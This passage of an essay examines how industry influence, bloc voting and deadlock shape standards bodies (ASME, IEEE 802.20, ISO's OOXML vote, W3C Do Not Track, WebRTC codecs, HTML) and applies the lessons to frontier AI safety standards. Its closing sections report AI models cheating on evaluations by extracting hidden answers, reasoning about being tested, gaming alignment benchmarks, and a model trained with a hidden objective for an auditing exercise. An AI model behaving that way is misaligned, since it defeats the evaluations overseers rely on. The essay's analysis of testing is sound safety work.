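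Hydrolevel found out months later and asked for a correction. By the time the subcommittee considered the request, James had become its chairman. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the original letter and added a warning that James had suggested. ASME later investigated the matter internally, failed to discover his part in the original inquiry, and praised him for being forthright. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

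Hydrolevel sued and eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. An appeals court sent back the original award of about $7.5 million against ASME as excessive. The Supreme Court later held that ASME was liable too, because Hardin had acted with ASME's apparent authority.

In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive wrote that James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for the company's products was a major reason for its success. The executive called this a planned strategy and cited the company's market share of more than 70%. Evidence this direct seldom becomes public, so it is hard to know how common such strategies are.

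In dissent, Justice Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and could not police every answer. But ASME had already found a fairly cheap safeguard, which was to publish all written technical inquiries and its replies. It corrected a few of the replies after reviewing them. A standard for AI models would need many such interpretations, for example on whether a developer must repeat its safety tests after retraining part of a model. If a subcommittee chairman employed by a developer could answer privately, rivals and the public might never learn that the requirement had changed.

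### IEEE 802.20

In the mid-2000s, an IEEE working group called 802.20 was trying to write a standard for mobile broadband. Qualcomm, which makes wireless chips and owns many wireless patents, submitted a proposal in October 2005. By January 2006 the group was considering only a joint proposal from Qualcomm and the Japanese company Kyocera.

An Intel engineer alleged that the 802.20 group included 20 or more consultants who seemed to be voting improperly as a bloc, according to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). A proposal before the group won majorities in March and May, and Intel and Motorola appealed. Jerry Upton, the group's chair, was a Qualcomm consultant, as RCR Wireless reported in *Qualcomm, Intel trade barbs over 802.20 suspension*. The magazine described this as not very surprising, since most people who write standards have some corporate loyalty. Intel was promoting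 a competing technology, Mobile WiMAX, which gave it a reason to slow the group down.

The IEEE's Standards Board had been looking into the group for months. On 5 May it warned participants that it suspected their disclosure of affiliations was "materially incomplete" (quoted in Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). On 8 June the board suspended the group until October. Mills (2006, *Status of 802.20*) cited repeated appeals, unusually bitter disputes, and a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance. In September the board decided to replace all the group's officers, Government Technology reported.

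The board also wanted supervisors with no stake in the dispute, so the IEEE's executive committee for this family of standards met in October to identify them. After members had disclosed their interests, only two of those attending had no apparent conflict, according to the IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*. Those two then reviewed their colleagues, removed seven from decisions about 802.20 and cleared nine. Nobody from outside the industry took part, though the two may have judged every case correctly.

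The IEEE also tightened its disclosure rules. Each member had to name any person or organisation that had paid for or sponsored their participation, directly or indirectly, and the parent company of each. Minutes would list the affiliations of everyone present. A consultant whose contract required secrecy had to get a waiver or give up the vote. If a member's disclosure was misleading, other people with the same affiliation could also lose their right to take part.

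Disclosure did not solve the problem. In July 2007, the new chair reported that one company had 32% of the voting members and, at some meetings, 65% of the quorum, according to minutes from the IEEE (2007). Another group had 28%, enough to block progress at some meetings. Some members had never voted no on anything important, and others had never voted yes. The minutes don't name the company, but in 2006 Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* had estimated Qualcomm's share of the votes at between two-thirds and three-quarters. That estimate is more plausible as a share of those attending a particular meeting than of the full membership.

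That evening the supervisors voted 7–0 to give each organisation one vote, effective immediately. By the third day of the meeting, 19 organisations had registered to vote, so a company that had supplied about a third of the members now had roughly 5% of the votes.

When the draft went to a wider IEEE ballot, officials sorted 153 people into 70 blocs and gave each bloc one vote. Under the IEEE's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure*, a single negative vote with a comment made the whole bloc's vote negative, however many members approved. The committee told each person their provisional bloc and invited corrections. Nikolich reported in *+++OPEN ACTION ITEMS+++Message from Nikolich to the EC Vote by UCEC* that only ten people replied and that the committee made two adjustments.

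In a repeat ballot in 2008, 44 blocs approved the draft and 14 opposed it with comments. The IEEE's *RECIRCULATION RESULTS* gave an approval rate of 75.9%, just above the required 75%. One bloc switching from yes to no would have lowered it to 74.1%. Counting people individually would have given 77.3%, so counting by bloc made little difference to this result. It probably mattered more in the working group, where one company had supplied a large share of the members.

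The IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but it was little used. By then most mobile operators were preparing to adopt a different technology, LTE. A dispute over control of the committee had taken up much of the time when operators might have adopted the standard.

### Office Open XML at ISO

A company that wants an ISO standard needs support from national bodies, many of which consult committees open to local companies. Microsoft relied on this system when it sought ISO approval for Office Open XML, the file format it had designed for Office 2007. ISO had already published a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Some governments planned to require a standard format for their own files, so approval was worth a great deal to Microsoft.

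Ecma International, an industry association, adopted Microsoft's format in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure, which skipped the usual drafting stages and left national bodies five months to review about 6,000 pages. In the run-up to the vote, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology grew from 30 to 41 participating members. Participating members' votes determine whether a draft meets the two-thirds requirement, and most of the new members voted yes.

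The most awkward vote for Microsoft was in Sweden. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it met in late August 2007. The committee approved the format by 25 votes to 6. It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had emailed partners suggesting they would receive marketing support for taking part. Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy, that it had quickly withdrawn the offer, and that nobody had received any money.

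The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once. The late arrivals had broken no rule by joining and paying their fees. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

The international ballot closed on 2 September, and the format failed both of ISO's tests. Of the 32 participating members that voted for or against, only 17 (53%) approved. Across all national bodies, 18 of 69 votes (26%) were negative, just above the limit of a quarter. Microsoft emphasised that 51 countries had supported the format. It had also accused IBM of running a worldwide campaign against the format, and IBM was lobbying hard.

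National bodies had sent in more than 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. In February 2008 their delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about 1,000 responses that Ecma had drafted. They had time to discuss only a minority of these and decided most of the rest in a single written ballot. Countries then had 30 days to change their September votes. This time 75% of the participating members voting for or against approved (24 of 32), and only 14% of national votes were negative (10 of 71).

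Some countries probably changed their votes because Ecma had fixed problems they raised. Critics of the format agreed that the text had improved. Other countries may have responded to pressure from Microsoft or its customers. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because countries did not have to give reasons for voting yes.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Their complaints included the mass vote in Geneva and the use of a fast track for such a long and disputed document. The heads of ISO and IEC advised against taking the appeals further. They said that the process had followed the rules and that the delegates had accepted the written ballot. ISO also said that each national body was responsible for how it reached its position. In August 2008 the organisations announced that none of the appeals had won the required two-thirds support on their technical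 boards. ISO and IEC published the standard that November.

ISO's answer was consistent with its structure, but it left nobody responsible for checking whether one company's partners had joined committees in many countries at the same time. The Swedish institute could examine one committee in Stockholm, and ISO could count the countries' votes.

Martin Bryan, who led a working group on document formats, complained in December 2007 that many countries had joined its parent subcommittee only for the Microsoft vote. By his account, about two-thirds of the newer members had since ignored their duty to vote on anything else, and several unrelated ballots had failed because too few members responded.

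### People who speak only for themselves

The IETF deals with corporate power partly by treating participants as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. An engineer at Google therefore has no more formal authority than a student and can disagree with Google in public.

But Google still decides whether the engineer gets promoted. Treating people as individuals also makes coordination harder to see, because nobody has to disclose that 20 participants share a client. The IETF does consider employers when it chooses its leaders. Its nominating committee has ten voting members, drawn at random from volunteers, and no more than two may have the same primary affiliation. No similar limit applies to the people who answer a last call.

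Disclosure rules like the IEEE's would help a chair recognise a bloc. They work best when participants must disclose who pays for their participation as well as who employs them, since a consultant may truthfully name a one-person firm as an employer. Even the 802.20 rule had gaps, because it covered only support for work on that standard. An AI developer could give a university laboratory $2 million for unrelated research, and the laboratory's director could then join a safety committee at the university's expense. Under that wording, the director would not have to disclose the grant or any shares in the developer.

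### One vote for each organisation

When each organisation has one vote, sending 20 employees gains it no extra votes, but someone has to decide what counts as an organisation. The IEEE's ordinary rules for the 802 family of standards didn't define the term. Gilb's *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* gave this as one reason to end the experiment with voting by organisation once the standard was finished.

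A company can get round the rule by cooperating with others. Qualcomm and Kyocera made a joint proposal but kept separate votes because they were separate companies. A developer with 30 friendly suppliers and customers could gather many more votes this way.

Grouping voters into blocs may hurt independent experts more than large companies. In the 802.20 ballot, most universities had their own vote, but independents and consultants without a disclosed sponsor shared one. The IEEE listed more than 30 entries in that bloc, including a retired person, several utilities and a national water commission. Qualcomm also had one vote. The grouping stopped a company from multiplying its votes through supposedly independent consultants, but it left real independents with very little influence. Because one negative comment decided a bloc's vote, a single member could override the rest of the bloc.

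### Balance on a 15-seat committee

ANSI tries to prevent dominance by balancing interests. Its rules define dominance as using superior leverage, strength or representation to exclude fair consideration of other views. The IEEE uses similar wording but also counts obstruction, so the 802.20 supervisors had to look for attempts to block a standard as well as to force one through. Applying either definition requires judgement. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

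The balance test is easier to apply. Each committee member belongs to an interest category, and the categories usually include at least producers, users and general interest. Under ANSI's historical criteria, no category should have more than one-third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on other committees. These limits are flexible. A committee that exceeds them has to look for more members from other categories, and ANSI can approve a different formula.

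Suppose a committee of 15 is writing a safety standard for frontier AI. Under the one-third limit, AI developers can have at most five seats. The committee gives another five to users of AI models and the last five to academics, auditors and civil-society groups, so it is balanced on paper.

But the users might be three cloud providers that rent out the developers' models and two software companies that build products on them. Each label is accurate, and all five companies would lose money if the standard delayed a release. They and the developers hold ten seats, two-thirds of the committee. ANSI gives two-thirds of those voting as an example of a suitable approval threshold, so the ten could pass a weak standard even if everyone else opposed it.

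A higher threshold would stop them, but it would also make it easier for the developers to block a strict standard:

| Approval needed | Yes votes needed if all 15 vote | No votes that block | Five developers acting alone | Developers and allies with ten seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | Cannot pass or block | Can pass or block |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 4 | Can block | Can block but not pass |

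Even under the two-thirds rule, the five developers can block a draft if one other member abstains, because nine votes out of 14 is only 64%. Blocking an interoperability standard may just leave companies using different formats, but blocking a safety standard lets the developers carry on as before. A threshold that protects minorities could therefore suit them very well.

The choice of categories matters at least as much as the threshold. An ANSI (2026) notice lists three categories (producer, user and general) for a standard on measuring liquid flow in heating and cooling equipment. Another ANSI notice lists nine, including labour, insurance and enforcing authorities, for an NFPA standard on the qualifications of fire-service analysts. Having nine categories can bring in people a simpler scheme would overlook. It also makes the one-third test easier to pass, since several small categories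 with the same financial interest can add up to a majority.

A committee could instead group members by who would gain or lose money from a stricter rule. It would need to look at investments and large contracts as well as ownership. The IEEE's disclosure rule for 802.20 treated one company as another's parent only if the first controlled more than half of the second. Microsoft has a minority stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have minority stakes in Anthropic, so that test would count all five as independent of one another.

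## What happens when opponents block a standard or leave

When a committee can neither satisfy its objectors nor overrule them, usually continued negotiation delays the standard, the committee weakens the draft until the objectors accept it, or one side leaves. All three can happen in a single dispute.

### Holding out until the other side gives in

Economists have modelled this kind of deadlock as a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009; final version in the RAND Journal of Economics, 2012) describes two companies that each sponsor a proposal for the same standard. Each company knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. The companies can't pay each other or merge their proposals, so the contest lasts until one of them concedes.

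Both companies then benefit from the standard in proportion to its quality, but the winner benefits more, perhaps because it owns the patents or has a product ready to sell. Farrell and Simcoe call this gap vested interest. At each moment, a company weighs what it would lose by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival is about to give in. A company with a strong proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The better proposal therefore wins, but only after a delay.

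Suppose the winner gets W for each point of quality and the loser gets L. The measure of vested interest is v = (W − L)/L. A company whose proposal has quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ/K(q))

where r is the rate at which both companies discount future benefits, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as q. Doubling the vested interest doubles the delay. If there is none, the worse proposal's sponsor concedes at once.

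For example, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The winner gets 3 for each point of quality and the loser gets 2. A company with a proposal of quality 50 then holds out for about 17 months, and one with a proposal of quality 80 for about five years. If these two compete, the better proposal wins after 17 months. If both proposals are excellent, the companies hold out for years even though the choice between them hardly matters.

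Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better and can only decide when to stop the contest and toss a coin. Waiting helps because companies with poor proposals drop out early. In the example, the best time to step in is after 17 months, when any proposal still in the contest must be worth at least 50. The neutral participant should step in sooner if the vested interest is larger.

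The table shows the example's results for two levels of vested interest. It gives the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced to account for the time spent waiting.

| How the committee chooses | Winner gets 3, loser 2 | Winner gets 3, loser 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Waiting until one side concedes | 59 | 46 |
| Coin toss by a neutral participant at the best time | 60 | 55 |
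| Picking the better proposal at once, if anyone could | 67 | 67 |

The neutral participant adds almost nothing if the vested interest is small. If it is large, choosing by coin toss on the first day is better than waiting for a concession.

A real committee would probably not toss a coin, but it could let a neutral member cast the deciding vote. This wouldn't work if the committee required unanimity, because the losing company could still refuse. With three members and a two-thirds rule, though, the neutral member can end the contest by siding with either company. Farrell and Simcoe warn that such a simple rule would be easy to manipulate, because each side can recruit allies. An openly random choice might also encourage companies to submit weak proposals.

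They doubt that meeting more often would help much, since the companies in their model negotiate continuously and still face delays. IEC reported in 1994 that it had cut the time for final approval and publication by 60%, but that preparing and developing standards still took about as long as before.

The model leaves out some advantages of large companies, which can often wait longer than small ones, so a large company's proposal might win without being better. The model also assumes that both companies prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is reasonable for two modem makers, but a company facing a costly safety rule may prefer having no standard.

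### Eight extra months at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tested whether commercial conflict slows standard setting at the IETF. The study, published in the American Economic Review in 2012, covers 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was turning from an academic network into a business. The main analysis uses drafts that were revised at least once, and those that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days.

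Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list whose addresses ended in .com or .net, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A group with a higher ratio might also be tackling harder technical problems, so comparing groups directly could mislead. Simcoe therefore compared standards with informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies should have less reason to fight over them because the IETF does not endorse them as standards.

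Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The effect was largest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing new products fastest. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer on the same comparison. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since they could not trade patent licences or support on other standards.

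The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents only within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days in a version that accounts for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track. The direction is the same in every version, but email addresses are only a rough measure of people's interests.

The comparison also assumes that nobody has a commercial reason to delay an informational document. The ML-KEM draft was informational, and people fought over it for more than a year. If similar fights were common in the 1990s, Simcoe's method would understate the effect of commercial conflict, because that conflict would have delayed the baseline documents too.

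The study also doesn't show that the delays were bad for internet users. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve over time, so some waiting is worthwhile. Earlier drafts of the study found that standards that took longer received more citations from other documents. The extra time may have made those standards better, or people may have argued longer over the important ones.

### Agreeing on less

A committee can avoid a long delay by weakening its draft. Suppose five AI developers are negotiating a safety standard whose strictness runs from 0 (no requirement) to 10. The strictest levels they will accept are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9.

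| Approval needed | Strictest standard that can pass | Developers voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | All five |
| Four of five | 4 | Those with limits of 4, 5, 7 and 9 |
| Three of five | 5 | Those with limits of 5, 7 and 9 |

Under unanimity, the least willing developer sets the standard for everyone. If that developer's limit fell to 0, there would be no standard, even if the other four developers' limits stayed the same.

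These results assume that strictness can be measured on one scale, that each developer votes for anything up to its limit, and that the committee adopts the strictest version that can pass. They also assume that developers are honest about their limits. Under the four-of-five rule, the developer with a limit of 4 could claim that its limit was 3, and the standard would drop to 3. The developer with a limit of 9 can't raise the standard by claiming a higher limit.

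The last assumption is that developers comply even when outvoted. If the standard is voluntary, two of the five developers may ignore a standard of 5. Whether that is worse than a standard of 2 that everyone follows depends on the kind of danger. If any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the weaker standard might protect people better. If the harm grows with the number of unsafe models, having three developers follow a standard of 5 may be preferable. A law making the standard compulsory would remove this problem and most of the case for requiring unanimity.

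A committee can also weaken a draft by keeping its strict-sounding goal but removing the requirements that would achieve it. Something close to this happened to the W3C's standard for online tracking.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a browser setting that asks websites and advertisers not to follow a person's activity from site to site. The browser simply adds a short line, "DNT: 1", to each request for a page or an advertisement. The hard part was deciding what a company had to do when it received that line.

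A W3C working group began meeting in September 2011 to answer it. Its participants included browser makers, advertising companies, consumer groups, privacy researchers and a representative of European data-protection regulators. They planned one specification for the signal and another for how to comply with it. The advertising industry had a reason to cooperate because American and European officials were pressing for a solution. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade bodies, promised to start honouring browser signals within nine months.

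The two sides meant different things by the signal. Consumer groups wanted "Do Not Collect", under which outside companies would stop gathering most data about the user. Advertisers preferred "Do Not Target", under which they would stop showing advertisements based on browsing history but could still collect the data. They said they needed records to detect fraud and to prove to clients that their advertisements had appeared. The EFF replied that governments could demand any data a company kept, and that companies could change their privacy policies later.

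By the summer of 2013 the DAA was offering less than Do Not Target. The W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) describes the DAA's proposal, which would have let a company keep a profile of a person's interests if it deleted the addresses of the pages that person had visited. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. The company could keep using those scores to choose advertisements for someone who had turned on Do Not Track.

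The number of users sending the signal helps explain this retreat. Fewer than 2 million Americans had used the DAA's own opt-out by April 2013, according to a consumer advocate in the group. In July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau reported that 20–25% of users sent the browser signal, and he expected the figure to approach 50%. He told the group that treating the signal as an opt-out from targeted advertising was "no longer tenable". Microsoft had decided to turn the setting on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and antivirus programs and network equipment could also add the signal without asking the user. Advertisers could fairly object that many of these users had not made a choice. But honoring the signal for half of all users would also cost advertisers far more than honoring it for 1%, whether or not those users had chosen to send it.

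The chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, asked participants for objections to the DAA's proposal and to a rival draft Swire had prepared with W3C staff. On 15 July they announced that the group had rejected the DAA's text as the basis for further work. They thought Swire's draft fitted the group's mission better, partly because users would expect Do Not Track to stop targeted advertising. Fielding (2013), an Adobe engineer in the group, quoted their warning that they would not accept proposals that were "merely re-statements" of the main points they had rejected.

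One participant asked why the chairs called this a group decision when nobody had counted votes. Roessler (2013), of the W3C's staff, replied that the chairs had looked for the option with the weakest objections, as the W3C's rules required. Under those rules, chairs should prefer such an option even to one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. This approach resembles Resnick's account of rough consensus. The W3C chairs also gave far more detailed reasons than the TLS chairs did in 2026. However, the W3C chairs were judging the quality of arguments, while the advertisers' real power was that they could ignore the result.

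Both sides began to leave. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who wanted strong privacy rules, resigned in July because he saw no viable path to consensus. Swire left in August for a government panel on surveillance. The DAA withdrew in September, and AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* reproduces its letter. The DAA complained that the group had still not defined "tracking" after two years and that the chairs had ignored the W3C's procedures. It also argued that the W3C was designed to build consensus on technology, not public policy. It planned to develop its own browser-based system. Three of its member associations stayed in the W3C group, so the industry could still influence the text even though its main coalition had rejected the process.

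The remaining participants finished both specifications but kept the Do Not Track signal separate from the rules for obeying it. The signal specification became a Candidate Recommendation, the W3C's stage for testing a specification in practice, in August 2015. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to the W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, Jia (2019) wrote in the announcement, adoption "has not proceeded".

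*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text on the Do Not Track signal, is a Working Group Note, which the W3C does not endorse. It does not specify what a website must do to respect the user's preference, but it lets a site name a set of rules it claims to follow. The group's own rules, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), also ended as a Note, and no site had to adopt them. Someone who turned on Do Not Track therefore sent a clear request that nearly every recipient could ignore without breaking the standard.

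Websites had little reason to honour the Do Not Track signal. Tracking earned them money, few competitors had given it up, and American law generally did not require them to obey the signal. Yahoo stopped honouring it in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019, partly because sending the signal made a browser slightly easier to identify, which could help companies track it.

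A later signal called Global Privacy Control has done better than Do Not Track in California, where the law lets residents opt out of the sale of their data and regulators require many businesses to treat the signal as an opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims that it had ignored such requests, among other violations. The two signals use much the same technology, so the legal duty probably explains most of the difference.

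### Two video codecs

The IETF had a similar deadlock over video calls, but the companies involved needed a result. WebRTC is a set of standards for making audio and video calls from a browser without installing other software. A video codec compresses the picture for sending and reconstructs it at the other end. If two browsers have no codec in common, their users can't see each other, so the working group wanted every browser to support at least one particular codec.

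Cisco, Ericsson, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that favoured H.264, which many phones and conferencing systems already used. But product makers might have to pay for patent licences to use it. Google favoured VP8, which it owned and offered for free, and Mozilla also wanted a codec that open-source projects could use freely. However, Nokia claimed that VP8 infringed its patents, so using VP8 carried legal risk too.

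In October 2013 Cisco offered to release a free H.264 module and pay the licence fees. Mozilla accepted the offer for Firefox, but the following month the chairs still found no consensus for either codec. The group then considered many alternatives, including requiring H.261, a codec from 1988 whose patents had expired but whose picture quality was much worse.

In November 2014, the group settled on requiring browsers to support both VP8 and H.264, and the IETF published the rule as RFC 7742 in 2016. The companies had to build and maintain two codecs when one would have been enough, and some took years to comply. Safari supported only H.264 when it introduced WebRTC in 2017 and added VP8 in 2019. But any two browsers that followed the rule could exchange video.

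Farrell and Simcoe describe older committees that settled disputes by including rival options. The X.25 standard for data networks included incompatible options to placate companies that had already built different systems, and a committee on modems ended an impasse by putting both sides' protocols into its standard. Including both can reduce vested interest, because neither side has to abandon its product. But the resulting products may not work together if each manufacturer can choose a different option. The WebRTC group avoided this by requiring browsers to include both options.

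The same distinction would matter in a safety standard. If two groups of developers favour different tests for dangerous capabilities, a committee could require every model to pass both or let each developer choose one. Either version would look like a compromise that included both proposals. Requiring both tests would be at least as strict as either test alone, while offering a choice would let a developer take whichever test its model was more likely to pass.

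### The browser makers and HTML

Companies that lose an argument can also take their work elsewhere. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how the sponsor of a technology chooses which organisation will certify it. A friendly organisation asks for fewer changes, but its approval may not persuade users. The sponsor therefore picks the friendliest one that users will still trust. If users already find the technology attractive, they need less persuading, so the sponsor can use a friendlier organisation and make fewer concessions.

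Leading AI developers could be in that position. Businesses that already want a company's model may be satisfied with a lenient standards body's approval. A less popular developer might need approval from a more demanding body.

The history of HTML, the language of web pages, shows how much power some companies have when they leave. In the early 2000s the W3C was working on XHTML 2, a cleaner language that was incompatible with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending ordinary HTML to support web applications. Most of those voting opposed this. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to do the work themselves.

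The W3C changed course in 2007 and based its new version of HTML on WHATWG's draft. It gave up on XHTML 2 in 2009. The two organisations cooperated for a time, but the W3C wanted to finish a numbered version that people could cite, while WHATWG preferred a "living standard" that its editors revised continually. For several years they published differing specifications of HTML. Browser makers mostly followed WHATWG's, so web developers who relied on the W3C's could find that browsers implemented some features differently.

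In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing competing versions of HTML and a closely related specification. WHATWG would write the text under its own procedures, and the W3C would review snapshots and could endorse them as Recommendations. W3C participants also got ways to raise problems, including accessibility and privacy problems. The agreement ended the confusion for developers, but it gave the final decision on the text to a body that browser companies control.

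Anyone can propose a change to WHATWG's HTML standard, and an editor decides whether to accept it. A new feature normally needs interest from at least two browser makers and no opposition from the others. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the steering group that handles disputes the editors can't resolve. These rules keep out features that no browser will support, but they give each major browser maker something close to a veto. Outside groups, such as disability charities, depend on those companies to act on their proposals, however strong their case.

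*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) treats following a leader as an alternative to negotiating in a committee. The browser makers could lead because web pages have to work in their products. By contrast, when the EFF resigned from the W3C over copy protection, browsers continued to support copy protection. The DAA's departure from the Do Not Track group mattered more because the DAA's members operated much of the tracking the standard was supposed to limit.

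An exit can also end the work, as when the IETF closed its MARID group on forged email. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) mention an IEEE committee on short-range wireless networks that disbanded after three years because two rival alliances could not agree. Each alliance already had its own consortium, so neither needed the committee enough to concede.

### Who gains from a deadlock

The codec dispute hurt companies on both sides, because people are less likely to use video calling if they can't reach everyone they know. The companies could ship products before the IETF decided, and some did, but they still had a reason to agree. In the Do Not Track group, a deadlock left advertisers free to carry on as before. Consumer groups bore the cost of attending meetings and would gain nothing until a standard took effect.

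A safety standard would usually have the same imbalance. If a proposed test would cost a developer $2 million a month, and the developer spends $100,000 a month on taking part in the committee, each month of delay saves it a net $1.9 million. A charity that spends $5,000 a month on the same committee saves nothing from delay. Unlike the companies in Farrell and Simcoe's model, the developer has no reason to concede.

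Some developers might still want a standard quickly, because it could reassure customers, reduce the risk of lawsuits or impose costs on less careful rivals. A delay can be justified if the proposed test doesn't yet measure anything useful, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is raising a real scientific problem or stalling.

The consequences of failing to agree therefore affect the committee's bargaining from the beginning. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that their neutral participant could be a government agency that must choose by a deadline but will accept an industry agreement reached before then. This would put pressure on a developer only if it believed the deadline and expected the agency's choice to be worse for it than a compromise. The European standards for the AI Act are already late, so developers elsewhere have some reason to doubt such deadlines.

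If the law instead prohibited the release of a model until it had passed an approved test, developers would lose money every month that the committee failed to approve one, so they would probably push hard for an agreement. But people opposed to all releases could then keep the prohibition in place by delaying agreement, and might reject even a good test to do so.

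## Testing a specification by building it, and what could replace that test for safety

Engineers can settle some arguments about a protocol by building it. Two teams independently write software from the same specification, then try to connect their programs. If the connection fails, either one team has made a mistake or the specification can be read in two ways, and the engineers can usually trace the problem to a particular sentence. A student whose program works can win the argument against a senior engineer who predicted it would fail.

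In 2017, browser makers tested drafts of TLS 1.3, a new version of the web's encryption protocol, on ordinary users' connections. Some firewalls and other network equipment did not recognise the new opening messages and dropped the connections. The working group changed those messages to look like an older version's, and far fewer connections failed in later trials. The browser makers had measured the effect of the faulty equipment, so nobody had to guess how much of it was in use.

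### What the IETF and W3C require

The IETF's standards track has two levels. A specification can usually become a Proposed Standard without an implementation, though the IESG can ask for one if the protocol affects the core of the internet. An Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread deployment and successful use. RFC 6410, which set these terms in 2011, also excludes specifications with unused features that greatly increase complexity.

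Most specifications never reach the second level, so running code is usually persuasive evidence rather than a formal condition. Some working groups are stricter. The group responsible for BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between networks, generally wants two implementations before it sends a draft to the IESG.

The W3C requires "adequate implementation experience" before a specification becomes a Recommendation. It considers whether independent implementations of each feature work together and whether people other than the specification's authors built them, but it sets no fixed number of implementations. Many working groups' charters call for two implementations of every feature, both passing a public set of tests.

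In 2010 the W3C stopped work on Web SQL, a proposed database for web pages, because it required multiple independent implementations. Several browsers supported Web SQL, but all of them had built it on the same software, SQLite, so they would have agreed with one another even where SQLite departed from the specification.

### Why safety is harder to test

Software can work and still be insecure. SIKE and Dual EC ran in real software despite their security flaws, and both would have passed an interoperability test.

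Suppose a safety standard requires developers to test whether their models try to evade monitoring. One developer runs 50 easy scenarios, another runs 5,000 hard ones, and both say they comply. Their models don't have to connect to each other, so the difference between their tests doesn't cause anything to fail.

Rare harms also take a lot of testing to find. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a developer has to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. For one task in a million, the number is about three million. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for some models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the environment in which it was being evaluated.

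The incentives differ too. A company whose protocol doesn't work soon gets complaints from its customers, so it wants to find faults early. An AI developer that finds a danger before release may have to delay a profitable product, so it may prefer a test that finds nothing.

### Two teams and one verdict

A committee could borrow the idea of independent implementations by having two teams apply a draft safety standard to the same model. If one team passes the model and the other fails it, the text is probably too vague. The British government has similarly recommended that companies set risk thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached them (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*).

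Present methods can fall far short of this. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
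|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. If a standard set a limit of 100 hours and did not mention cheating, two careful teams could reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

A published test protocol would fix such choices in advance, but it would also show developers what to train for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A committee could publish the method and scoring rules and keep the individual tasks secret, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever chose the tasks.

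Agreement between the teams would show that the text is clear, but not that the test catches dangerous models. Suppose each team misses a serious fault in 10% of the models that have it. Both will miss it in only 1% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss it in 10% if they use the same flawed test. The Web SQL browsers had the same weakness.

Researchers can look for shared blind spots by planting a fault. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

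### Trial use and incident records

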